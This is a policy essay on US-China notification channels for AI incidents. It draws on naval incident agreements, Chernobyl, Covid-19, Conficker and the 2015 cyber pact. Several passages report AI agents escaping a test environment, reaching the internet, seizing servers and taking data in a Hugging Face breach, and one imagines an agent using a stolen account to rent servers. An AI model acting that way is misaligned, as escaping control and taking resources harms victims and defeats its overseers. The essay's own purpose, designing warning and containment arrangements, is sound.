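### Leverage, or a licence to patrol

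American officials often accuse China of treating these channels as a reward it can withdraw. The U.S. Naval Institute essay notes that over two decades Beijing has repeatedly ordered its defence ministry to break off agreed contacts, usually over Taiwan. It suggests that in China's system a promise by one ministry does not bind the whole government, and proposes an agreement between the two governments instead. The AI incident channel already has that advantage, because the two presidents agreed to it, but Beijing could still order a new AI office to stop answering, as it has with the defence ministry.

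The United States also breaks off military contacts in protest, as it did with Russia over Crimea. In 1985 it even postponed the Incidents at Sea review, from May to November, after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany. But it mostly kept those reviews separate from its other disputes with Moscow, whereas when China broke off military contacts in 2022, it included the maritime talks.

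China objects to the patrols themselves. After the Hainan collision, Beijing called American reconnaissance off its coast a threat to its security. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from the waters and airspace near China. Rules that make close encounters safer also make it easier for the US to keep flying there, and following them could look like accepting that the flights are lawful. The two governments disagree about what a country may forbid within 200 nautical miles of its coast, so their delegations often fail to address each other's points. Soviet negotiators had less reason to object, because the Soviet Union wanted its own fleet to be free to sail off other countries' coasts.

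This objection explains why Beijing is cautious about rules for encounters, but it does not explain much of what Beijing has done. Beijing accepted such rules in 2014 and 2015. It later cancelled talks over a visit to Taipei and refused a call about a balloon that had flown over American soil, and the leverage explanation fits those decisions better. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, since a government that sees little benefit in a channel loses little by closing it.

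Americans have also objected. Pedrozo, who was an adviser when the Pentagon negotiated the 1998 agreement, argued against signing an agreement with China modeled on the 1972 one, partly because it would raise the standing of the Chinese navy. That argument is weaker now, because the navy had no aircraft carrier then and has three today. His concern about civilian vessels is still relevant, since an agreement between navies would not cover them. In 2009, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels tried to snag a cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of the ship.

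The objection about patrols is weaker for AI incidents, because warning Washington about an agent on a Chinese network does not imply that the agent was entitled to be there. Both governments could also state that following a safety procedure does not concede any right to be in the area. But the danger that one side will suspend meetings is just as great. A partial remedy, based on Cifrino's argument from 1980, would be to fix the dates of meetings in the agreement and make them the place for complaints, so that skipping one would breach the agreement.

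### A drone that nobody ordered

Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a military crisis involving AI into initiation, action, effect and response. If an armed American uncrewed vessel left its patrol area in the South China Sea and headed for a Chinese destroyer, the initiation might be a software error, a distorted signal or a human order. The action would be the vessel's approach, and the effect might be a collision. China's response could range from pushing the vessel away to striking the ship that launched it. If the response also relied on AI, that system could also fail and worsen the crisis.

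A Chinese captain who sees a weapon coming towards him cannot tell whether a program has failed or an admiral has given an order. A warning would be most useful between the weapon's launch and its impact, perhaps only minutes apart, so the first message would have to go from ship to ship. The attachés and the yearly meeting would be used later.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement sets rules for conduct, and that approach has an advantage when an uncrewed American vessel comes too close to a Chinese ship. The vessel breaks such rules whatever the reason, so the Chinese captain can object without proving intent, and the American side can apologise without opening its software to inspection. But the rules are addressed to commanders, who can hear a complaint and change course. With no crew on board, a named officer at the unit that launched the vessel would have to take on that duty.

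#### What the owner would signal

The US-Russian code already covers part of what an owner would need to say. The table lists the most useful signals from the U.S. Navy's 2008 instruction, with a possible use for each.

| Signal | Present meaning | Use for an uncontrolled craft |
|---|---|---|
| PJ3 | The sender has a steering casualty | The craft is moving but does not respond to steering commands |
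| QF1 | The sender has stopped its engines | The craft is adrift |
| NB1 | Unattached survey equipment lies in a given direction | The problem is with a craft some distance from the ship that is signalling |
| PP8 | Dangerous operations are in progress, so please keep clear in a given direction | Stay away from the craft |
| ZL1 | The signal is received and understood | The other captain knows about the problem |

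An adapted code would need new signals for the owner to tell the other side that nobody ordered the craft's movements, whether it is armed, and whether the other side may disable it. The first two would help the captain judge the threat. The owner would then radio the craft's last known position, course and speed.

The vessel could also show two red lights in a vertical line, the signal that international collision rules prescribe for a ship unable to manoeuvre properly. This would work for a broken rudder, but it would be less reliable if the vessel's software had assessed the situation incorrectly, because the same software might not detect a problem and so leave the lights off. A separate device should therefore control them.

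Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who responds to Sisson in the same publication, proposes standard communication procedures for cases in which an AI-enabled military system has unintended effects. He also wants agreed ways to verify text and voice messages, because AI can imitate them. If a Chinese captain would hold fire because someone claiming to be American says the approaching vessel is out of control, an attacker has a strong reason to fake that message.

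#### What the other side should refrain from doing

Once the Chinese captain has a credible warning, he should avoid manoeuvres or simulated attacks that the vessel's sensors might read as hostile. He should give American ships room to retrieve it and should not strike its mother ship. The 1972 agreement, as the U.S. Navy applies it, also forbids deliberate interference with the other side's communications. Jamming could cut the link the operators are using to regain control, or it could stop the vessel with less danger than gunfire. The owner knows best which is more likely and should include that in the warning.

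No rule can require a captain to let a weapon hit his ship. The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which applied the Incidents at Sea approach to land and territorial waters, does not affect the right of self-defence, and a rule for drones would have to preserve that right too. A captain will find it easier to wait if he knows when he may fire on a drone without its owner treating that as an attack.

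Kahl also suggests that both sides promise to require a human decision before any weapon is used in routine peacetime encounters. That would be stricter than the looser version of the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen. But the promise would cover only authorized conduct, so it couldn't stop a vessel that is no longer following its instructions.

#### Who may disable or recover it

The 1972 agreement and the US-China memoranda do not settle who may disable or recover an uncontrolled craft. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while the ship operating it was nearby. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and removed it for the safety of shipping. The Pentagon said the glider was clearly American property and the sailors had ignored radio requests to leave it alone. China returned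 it after five days. Its legal status was disputed even though it was unarmed and working as intended.

The 1989 *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations, 1990) is a better starting point. Under its procedures, as Raynova describes them, forces that enter the other country's territory by accident or in distress should follow instructions and either leave or go to a place the host country chooses. The host country must look after the people, protect their equipment, and help with repairs and departure. These duties apply even if nobody has told the host country why the forces came in. China was not a party to the agreement, and it treated the EP-3 at Hainan very differently.

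The balloon shows how hard it would be to apply such a rule to an uncrewed craft. It had no pilot to follow instructions, and China said its owner could not steer it. China acknowledged owning it only after the Pentagon had made its flight public. The 1989 procedures would not have applied either if the balloon was civilian, as China said, because they cover armed forces.

A workable rule for drones could depend on where the drone is and how dangerous it has become. On the high seas, the owner would have the first chance to stop and retrieve it. In another country's waters or airspace, that country could disable it after trying to contact the owner. A crew in immediate danger could act at once, wherever the drone was. Whoever recovered the drone would have to report the recovery and return it to the owner within a fixed time.

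The weakest part of that rule is the return of the craft. A military drone's software is what the other side would most like to study, and a promise not to examine it is nearly impossible to check. The owner might prefer to have the craft sunk, so the procedure should let the owner request that.

Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on which craft the rule covers. Kahl points out that an observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, so a rule limited to AI systems would lead to arguments during an incident over whether it applied. It would be simpler to cover any uncrewed military craft that its owner cannot control, but even then the two governments would need shared terms. In 2024 American and Chinese experts compared their governments' definitions of "unmanned systems" but did not try to merge them, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the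 groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

Godek and Elmgren would adapt the 1998 consultations and other defence channels to military AI, and would also model a separate AI dialogue on the 1998 format. The maritime talks seem the natural place to work out drone signals, since naval officers already attend them and the subject is narrow. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, suggests contested maritime zones as a subject for joint exercises in his response to Sisson. Crews could start with an unarmed vessel and a staged steering failure. The US-Russian code has a signal, ZF1, that a crew sends to another ship when it wants to practise.

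## Chernobyl, Covid-19 and the duty to warn other countries

Governments have also had to decide when to warn each other about dangers that spread across borders unintentionally. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 led to two conventions on nuclear accidents, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 led to a revision of the International Health Regulations. The United States and China joined all three agreements, so both have already accepted a duty to warn other countries in peacetime. Covid-19 later tested the health regulations in China.

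### How Sweden found the Chernobyl cloud

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until Monday evening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cite Local Officials’ Misjudgment* (1986), and by then Swedish scientists had worked out roughly what had happened.

On Monday morning, radiation monitors at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant went off as workers left. The plant suspected its own reactors were leaking and sent most of its staff away, although the reactor buildings showed nothing abnormal. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the institute heard about Forsmark at around 10 a.m. and convened its emergency group half an hour later. A research centre 200 km down the coast soon reported high readings, and Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had them too.

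The best evidence came from air samplers that Sweden's defence research institute ran to detect foreign nuclear weapons tests. Its scientists heard about Forsmark at 12.15 and analysed a filter from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances showed that a reactor had failed, and that morning's wind data pointed to the Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. they had listed five possible sites, including Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion first fell on a plant in Lithuania, much closer to Sweden.

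Swedish officials asked Moscow whether one of its plants had leaked. Soviet authorities said no, the Los Angeles Times reported, but announced the accident within hours. In the announcement, quoted by UPI (1986), they said a reactor at Chernobyl had been damaged, measures were under way and victims were getting help. The quoted passage did not include when the accident happened, how much radiation had escaped or where it was heading. A spokesman for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body, said Moscow told the agency only on 29 April.

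Soviet leaders discussed the announcement on the Monday, according to the record in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). They knew the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and Anatoly Dobrynin said the Americans would notice "the spread of the radioactive cloud anyway". Nobody proposed warning the countries downwind. The only foreign governments anyone suggested informing were "friends" that bought Soviet reactor equipment, and Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public came first.

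Part of the delay came from poor information. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov told the meeting that Saturday's reports had been fairly calm and that the situation looked worse once senior officials reached the site. A government can hardly warn others of a danger that its own experts have underestimated. OpenAI's staff similarly underestimated the danger when they let the ExploitGym test continue in June 2026.

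### A duty to warn about reactors

On 26 September 1986, five months after the accident, the IAEA's member states adopted a convention on early notification and another on assistance. The notification convention took effect a month later and the assistance convention the following February, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997). China ratified both in 1987 and the United States in 1988.

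The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a warning when three conditions are met. The accident must involve a facility or activity of the state, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another country. The convention sets no numerical threshold for significance, so the government that had the accident has to judge it. When Italy signed, it objected that governments should report every accident, including those whose effects stay within their borders.

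Two features of this trigger would suit AI well. A state has to warn other countries about accidents at private companies as well as at its own plants, so under an AI version the US government would have to warn them if OpenAI lost control of its agents. The duty can also begin before anything has crossed the border.

The warning comes in two parts. The government must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever it has on a list of further points:

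- the facility or activity involved
- the "assumed or established" cause and how the accident is likely to develop
- what has escaped, in what form and quantity, and how it will probably behave over time
- weather conditions and the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site

The government only has to send the information it has at the time, but it must send more as the emergency develops. It must also respond promptly, as far as it reasonably can, when an affected country asks for more. OpenAI did roughly the opposite with the Australian portal when it waited to finish its investigation. An AI warning could come in two parts, the first giving the type of agent, when it got out and which systems it reached, and the second giving the accounts it used and the suspected cause.

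Each state must name a point of contact that is available at all times. As of late November 2026, the US-China AI channel still had no publicly known office of this kind.

The convention's list of facilities and activities omits nuclear weapons but includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which seems to cover a submarine's reactor. Under Article 3, states "may" give notice of other accidents. Britain declared when it signed that it would in practice report an accident to military equipment if the effects could cross a border, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Egypt noted in its declaration that all five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, had said they were ready to report such accidents voluntarily. India ratified on the basis of those assurances but called the omission of weapons a serious defect, since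 fallout from a weapon does as much damage as fallout from a power station.

India had a point, but the compromise got the nuclear powers to sign within months. Washington and Beijing could divide an AI agreement in the same way, with a binding duty for companies and research laboratories and a voluntary promise for the armed forces. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement shows that rivals can accept a binding duty for weapons too, though it covered only accidents that could start a nuclear war.

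### Help on request

Moscow also needed help. The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster* reported that a Swedish nuclear official had told Swedish radio that the Soviets had asked how to put out a reactor fire. The assistance convention sets terms for such requests in advance.

The *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law) allows any member state that needs help to ask any other, even if the accident began elsewhere. The requesting state must say, as far as it can, what kind of help it wants. The state it asks may refuse, but it must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and then reply.

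The requesting state has overall control of the operation on its territory, while the helpers directly supervise their own staff and equipment. The requesting state must protect the equipment and return it afterwards. The helpers are immune from arrest and legal proceedings for what they do as part of their duties. Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the assistance. They can agree on free help or repayment, and either can ask to end the arrangement at any time.

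These terms suggest a step between a duty to warn and a duty to act. If an American company's agent were running on Chinese servers, Beijing could ask the company's engineers how to recognise it and shut it down, while Chinese officials stayed in charge of the machines. The rule on confidential information would matter most, because Beijing would have to trust that the engineers weren't mapping a Chinese data centre for US intelligence, and the company would have to trust that its advice wouldn't help a Chinese competitor. The convention has no way to check that either side keeps such a promise.

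The United States and China both refused to be bound by the procedures in the notification and assistance conventions for taking disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. If one of them failed to report an accident, the other could complain but could not use those procedures to bring a case. The United States added that it would normally expect repayment for assistance, and China declined to protect helpers from claims for damage caused by gross negligence. These reservations do not weaken the duty to warn itself, but both governments clearly preferred a duty that no court could enforce against them, and they are unlikely to accept a stricter one for AI.

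### The health regulations as a procedure

The International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005, are more detailed. They require each country to have a national focal point, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times. The focal point gathers reports from inside the country and sends notifications to the WHO, though it may not decide alone whether to send them. In Britain, it seeks the health ministry's approval before notifying a confirmed case of a listed disease, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

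Officials decide what to report with a flowchart in an annex, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. It lists four diseases that countries must always report: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events of possible international concern, "including those of unknown causes or sources", officials ask four questions: whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO.

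The government has 48 hours to assess an event and, if notification is required, another 24 hours to send it (WHO's *Reporting events*). Under Article 6, the 24 hours start from the assessment, and the country must also report any health measures it has taken in response (quoted by the Council of the EU). According to a WHO briefing on the rules, the notification should include laboratory results and the number of cases and deaths, where available.

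Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets WHO consider reports from sources other than governments, such as doctors or news sites. Before acting on them, WHO must consult the country concerned and try to get it to verify them. Under Article 10, that country then has 24 hours to give an initial reply and share the public health information it has. If it refuses WHO's offer to work together, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough to justify doing so.

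### The four questions and an AI agent

Suppose an agent escapes its test environment at a company in Hangzhou and uses a stolen account to rent servers from a Chinese cloud provider. It has not damaged anything. Engineers shut down two servers, but the agent keeps renting new ones, and the account also works in the provider's data centres abroad. Chinese officials could answer reworded versions of the four questions as follows.

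| Health question | Version for AI | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Has the system done serious harm? | No |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is it doing something its developer did not expect? | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Does it have a way into computers in other countries? | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Might another government block services or suspect an attack? | Unclear |

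Two of the answers are yes, so Beijing would have to send a warning before the agent had hurt anyone, which is the method's appeal. On a fair reading, OpenAI could have answered yes to two of the questions by 5 July 2026, six days before the Hugging Face breach. By then its agents had reached the internet and taken control of an internal server.

A duty to warn could produce too many warnings, because agents often surprise their developers and any agent with an internet connection could in principle reach a foreign computer. The third question in the table is therefore whether the system already has a way in, such as a working password. The second question may also become less useful over time. If agents seize servers every month, officials could reasonably stop calling it unusual, even though it would be no less dangerous. Experts have proposed other thresholds designed for AI from the start.

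The time limits would need to change too. A warning sent at the end of the 72 hours allowed would have come too late for Hugging Face, even if the government had known about the break-in from the start, because the last recorded action came about two and a half days after agents first took confidential data.

### The first weeks of Covid-19

In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO had set up at its members' request, published its findings on how the world handled Covid-19. Its chronology shows how the regulations worked in the kind of outbreak they were meant for.

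Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual cases of pneumonia in December 2019. On 30 December the city's health commission sent its hospitals urgent notices about the cases. The notices leaked, and the next day WHO learned of the outbreak from public reports, including one picked up by an international disease-alert network. China's focal point had not notified WHO. On 1 January WHO asked China to verify the reports, and on 3 January China sent information on 44 patients.

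So WHO's power to ask questions worked before the duty to warn did. WHO could ask because enough information had become public in Wuhan. If the city had kept its notices secret, WHO might have asked days or weeks later.

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January. Two days later Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China. On 20 January Chinese authorities publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January.

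The panel concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, at the committee's first meeting. It thought the formal procedures were too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus, and that officials should have assumed early on that it could spread between people. But it described February 2020 as a lost month, when many governments had been warned and still waited to see what would happen.

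Arguments about what China concealed easily overlook the panel's criticism of February. A faster notification might have saved a week or two, but many countries then wasted more time than that. Similarly, Services Australia received an explicit warning about an intrusion and took five days to pass it to the national cyber agency. A duty to warn works only if the recipient knows what to do, and neither the nuclear conventions nor the health regulations can make a government act quickly on a warning.

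### Why governments stay quiet

A country that warns others often suffers for it quickly. When South Africa reported the omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, the United States, Britain and the European Union restricted travel from the region within days. Other governments could conclude that reporting an outbreak may bring the same restrictions on them. Under the health regulations, countries should not restrict travel and trade more than necessary, but there is no reliable way to enforce this.

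Disclosing an accident can also bring blame. According to the Los Angeles Times, ten days after Chernobyl, Soviet officials faulted local experts for misjudging the accident, while Soviet newspapers had spent more space attacking the West for its "hullabaloo" than explaining what had happened. An official who passes bad news upwards may also be held responsible for it, and that risk affects a government long before it has to decide whether to tell a foreign one.

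The rules themselves impose no comparable penalty for silence. The health regulations have no fines or sanctions, and a country goes to arbitration only if it agrees. The nuclear conventions let members opt out of outside judgment, as the United States and China did. The risk for a silent government is being found out. A cloud that neighbours can measure is hard to deny for long, so Dobrynin's remark about the Americans was the most practical argument anyone at the Politburo meeting made for an announcement.

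Both costs would apply to AI. If Beijing reported that a Chinese agent had escaped, Washington might cite the report as a reason for tighter chip controls. An American company whose agent caused trouble in China could lose customers or be banned there. The two governments could promise not to use a warning as grounds for trade measures, but that promise would be hard to keep once a member of Congress had read the warning. Keeping warnings confidential would help more, at least for incidents that victims haven't already made public. But it would also make it less risky for a government to stay silent, because outsiders would have no record of warnings to compare with what they later discovered.

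### The amendments Washington rejected

After Covid-19, the United States initiated a revision of the International Health Regulations (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). WHO's members adopted the amendments by consensus in June 2024. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency" category for the gravest threats and took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025.

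By then the United States had changed its position. It formally rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report. The deadline was the following day, according to a WHO notice (2024). The State Department and the health department complained that the amendments expanded WHO's role and were drafted without enough public input.

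In January 2025, Trump had already ordered the United States to leave WHO. Withdrawal takes a year, so it was due in January 2026. Leaving does not clearly end American duties under the older regulations, because some states that are not WHO members have joined them. But a duty to notify an organisation is less useful when the government has stopped working with it.

This history is discouraging for a global AI warning system run by an international body, which is closer to what Beijing says it wants from the United Nations, but less so for a channel between two governments. Washington objected to the powers of an organisation, and the September 2026 agreement creates no organisation. The notification convention also allows states to warn each other directly and encourages separate arrangements between pairs of countries. The drawback is that no international body would ask a government about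 reports of an incident, as WHO did on 1 January 2020. If Beijing saw reports of an escaped American agent and asked Washington about them, American officials might suspect their rival of trying to learn secrets.

### Outbreaks, missiles and reactors

AI incidents arguably resemble outbreaks more than missile launches. Missiles belong to governments, which normally know when they have launched one. A doctor is likely to see the first signs of an outbreak, and an engineer the first signs of an escaped AI agent, but they may not understand what they are seeing. Pathogens and AI agents can both spread by copying themselves. In either case, officials may have to act before they know whether the cause was an accident or an attack, and whoever controls the place where the problem appears usually has to contain it. Even a vague early warning is useful, because the recipient can start looking for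 the problem.

AI incidents resemble Chernobyl and Covid-19 least in how easily other countries can gather their own evidence. When a traveller fell ill in Thailand, doctors there could take a sample and identify the virus in their own laboratory, without access to a hospital in Wuhan. Sweden likewise analysed dust on a filter, and had a list of likely reactors within an hour of hearing about Forsmark. After an AI incident, the most useful evidence may be in one company's logs, as it was in the Hugging Face case, and the company can withhold it.

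Victims can still do some of the investigation themselves. The credentials and server names that Hugging Face and OpenAI matched on 20 July were a kind of sample, since each company held its own copy. An open-weight model is even closer to a virus culture. If investigators in two countries suspect the same published model, both can run it on their own computers and compare its behaviour with the traces they have found. They still could not learn from the model alone who had launched it or with what instructions, just as they could not learn from a virus's genetic sequence who first caught it.

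A virus also has no owner who can switch it off, whereas OpenAI could stop its agents because they depended on computers it controlled. While an agent depends on its developer like this, a reactor accident is probably a better comparison than an outbreak. The site is known, its operator has most of the facts, and a government has authority over both, so the notification convention fits quite closely. Once copies are running on machines the developer does not control, the health regulations become the better guide, especially because they allow action on outside reports and cover events with unknown causes. An agreement could start with the reactor model, which covers the kind of incident that has already happened, and later add rules for copies that spread beyond the developer's control.

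Both comparisons depend on someone other than the sender of a warning being able to detect the incident. Sweden had samplers in place to detect nuclear tests, and they also worked for a reactor accident. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the records that cloud providers and network operators keep for billing and security. If companies in both countries preserved those records for several months, officials could check a warning against evidence that the developer had never held, and a government tempted to stay quiet would have to consider that this evidence existed.

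## The Conficker worm and the 2015 US-China cyber agreement

After one government warns another that harmful software is loose, someone still has to stop it. In 2009, with little political backing, companies, researchers and internet registries, including China's, cut off a self-spreading program called Conficker from whoever controlled it. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would help each other deal with malicious cyber activity coming from their own territory, an agreement that had a great deal of political backing.

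### A worm that made its own address list

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. It appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had published a repair about four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 participants, reports that one research institute's monitoring system usually recorded about 3,000 break-in attempts an hour. By the morning after Conficker appeared, the system was recording 115,000 an hour.

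An infected computer mostly waited for instructions. Each day it calculated a list of 250 domain names (addresses such as example.com) and tried them every three hours. The worm's author could run the same calculation, register one of the names and leave new code there. But researchers worked out the calculation from the worm's code, so they also knew each day's names in advance. If they registered or blocked all the names first, the infected computers would find no instructions. They could also point the names at their own servers and see which computers connected.

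The US security company FireEye had tried this against an earlier network of hijacked computers, Srizbi. It succeeded for about two weeks, then could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control. The early work on Conficker looked just as hard to sustain. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that one firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. The firm asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

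In early February 2009 ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, researchers and several registries met in Atlanta. A registry runs all the domain names with a particular ending, such as .com or .org, so it can block a name without buying it. The registries agreed to block names, and ICANN waived its fees. This coalition became the Conficker Working Group.

### Why China's registry agreed

The worm's second version, released in late December 2008, also used domain names ending in .cn, which the Chinese registry CNNIC controls. Members of the group worried about getting China's cooperation and prepared the request carefully. ICANN staff helped the researchers contact CNNIC. According to The Rendon Group, the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a local holiday ended and easily shut down all the names that might be affected. Some analysts said the authorities even took over names that were already owned,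 without first checking who the owners were. ICANN's *Microsoft Collaborates with Industry to Disrupt Conficker Worm* (2009) listed CNNIC among the partners.

The request was easy to accept because it did not accuse China of anything, infected computers were in nearly every country, and CNNIC could block the domain names without revealing how its own systems worked.

Sharing data on infected computers was harder, and attempts to exchange it between the two countries caused conflict within the group. The group collected its records at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which members regarded as neutral, but China kept the records for .cn names on its own servers. Such records identify computers with a known weakness, so both governments had some reason to withhold them.

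### From 250 names to 50,000

Whoever wrote the worm was following the group's work. The group announced itself on 12 February 2009, and by the end of the month a new version of the worm was circulating. From 1 April, this version would generate 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. Each infected computer would try 500 of those names. The group had less than three weeks to reach registries in more than 100 countries.

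ICANN found that some of the contact details it held were wrong or led to people with no authority to act. Some registries would not block names without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a day's delay could hamper the response because the list of names changed daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it.

The Rendon Group says that the vast majority of country registries eventually cooperated. But *Conficker Survey* (Van Roste, 2009) found that 32% of the country registries surveyed had blocked the names or registered them for research institutions, and 46% had set up monitoring tools. The two sources may define cooperation differently, since a registry could help by monitoring the names without blocking them.

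The routine worked for months. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes a group of more than 300 organisations that sent registries updated lists of domain names each month, covering several months ahead. Automatic checks confirmed that each name was blocked before the day the worm would use it.

### Where the national emergency teams were

Many countries have a computer emergency team that collects reports of attacks and coordinates the response. These teams played little part in the effort against Conficker, though they might seem the natural link between governments. Members of the American team, US-CERT, joined the group's mailing list only in mid-March 2009, about four months after the worm appeared. The US government did fund some of the research that analyzed the worm, and individual officials were in touch with members of the group, so one participant was too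 harsh in describing the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

Van Roste also found that country registries elsewhere had heard about Conficker from ICANN (61%) or the media (39%), among other sources, but not from national authorities.

Several participants nevertheless wanted the US government in a supporting role, because they thought American leadership would politicise cooperation with other countries. This is a fair argument for letting technical staff make the requests. Emergency teams still should have learned about the worm sooner, and a US-China channel for AI incidents would only work if such teams already knew each other. Piscitello describes an ICANN proposal for a domain name system emergency team that would help operators share information and coordinate their response to threats. ICANN's security staff were separately studying how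 to keep contact details accurate.

### What the group stopped and what it left

Estimates of the number of infections varied widely. Several computers can share one internet address, and a computer's address can change. The figures below come from The Rendon Group, except the October 2009 figure, which comes from Piscitello.

| Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million computers | First version |
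| Peak | 15 million computers | One company's estimate, which others thought too high |
| April 2009 | More than 1 million internet addresses | The 50,000-name version |
| October 2009 | About 7 million systems | All three main versions |
| About November 2009 | 5 to 13 million computers | First two versions |
| Early December 2009 | 300,000 to 400,000 internet addresses | The 50,000-name version |

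Infections with the version of Conficker that generated 50,000 domain names a day declined, but infections with the two older versions hardly did. Many of the computers still infected ran pirated copies of Windows, whose owners were less likely to install security updates. In May 2010, Piscitello still put the number of infected computers in the millions.

The group thought its greatest success was keeping the worm's author from taking control of the infected computers, and its greatest failure was that so many of them stayed infected. Members called the clean-up an "absolute failure" or said they had "barely even touched" it. Some thought they should have started sooner, and one thought cleaning up the computers had never been possible.

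The group's success was incomplete. In March 2009 human error left a few domain names unblocked, and in total nearly a million computers picked up the new version. In April the worm's author used direct connections between infected computers to install spam software and a fake antivirus program, which blocking names could not prevent. Participants believed that a determined author would have found more openings. Nobody knows whether the group defeated this author or the attention scared the author off.

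### The promise of September 2015

The second precedent, the 2015 cyber agreement, followed US accusations of Chinese hacking. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the summer of 2015 it was preparing sanctions. Just before Xi's visit, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

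On 25 September the two governments announced an agreement. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies an advantage. They also agreed to give "timely responses" to requests for information and assistance concerning malicious cyber activity. Each would cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and reduce malicious activity from its territory, and would report back on the results. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) uses the same words about timely responses, so Beijing had publicly accepted that obligation too.

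A ministerial dialogue was to meet twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests. The US attorney general and homeland security secretary would chair it for the United States. China would send a minister-level official, with representatives of its police, justice and state security ministries and its internet regulator. Lynch and Johnson, who held the two American posts, described the dialogue in *Joint Statement* as a way to ensure that both sides kept their commitments. If problems arose with a request, officials could take it to a higher level over a new hotline.

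Unlike the September 2026 texts on AI, these terms specified the participants and how often they would meet. But they did not require either government to warn the other. They only required a government to answer requests for help from the victim's government, and that duty is of little use against an agent that the victim has not noticed.

The duty to answer was also loosely worded. The agreement didn't define "timely" in hours, cooperation had to be consistent with each country's laws, and governments would provide updates "as appropriate". EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* described the response clause as the start of a way to check compliance, and argued that without such a check the promise on theft would be just for show.

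The ministerial dialogue met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016, roughly on schedule. Neither government appears to have published how many requests it sent, received or answered, or whether anyone used the hotline in a real case. There is therefore almost no public evidence of whether the clauses most relevant to an AI emergency worked.

### Did commercial hacking fall?

The evidence on theft is better. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 groups that the company believed were operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that the monthly total of break-ins was more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and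 government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

FireEye found only 262 break-ins in the whole period, but Lawfare reports that FireEye's chart shows 60 to 70 active ones a month in 2014, so the chart must count a long intrusion in each month it lasted. A lower monthly total could therefore mean that hackers broke into fewer networks, or that victims removed them sooner. The totals for the last few months may also be too low, because some victims would not yet have found the intruders. FireEye also knew only about the break-ins it learned of through its customers and investigations.

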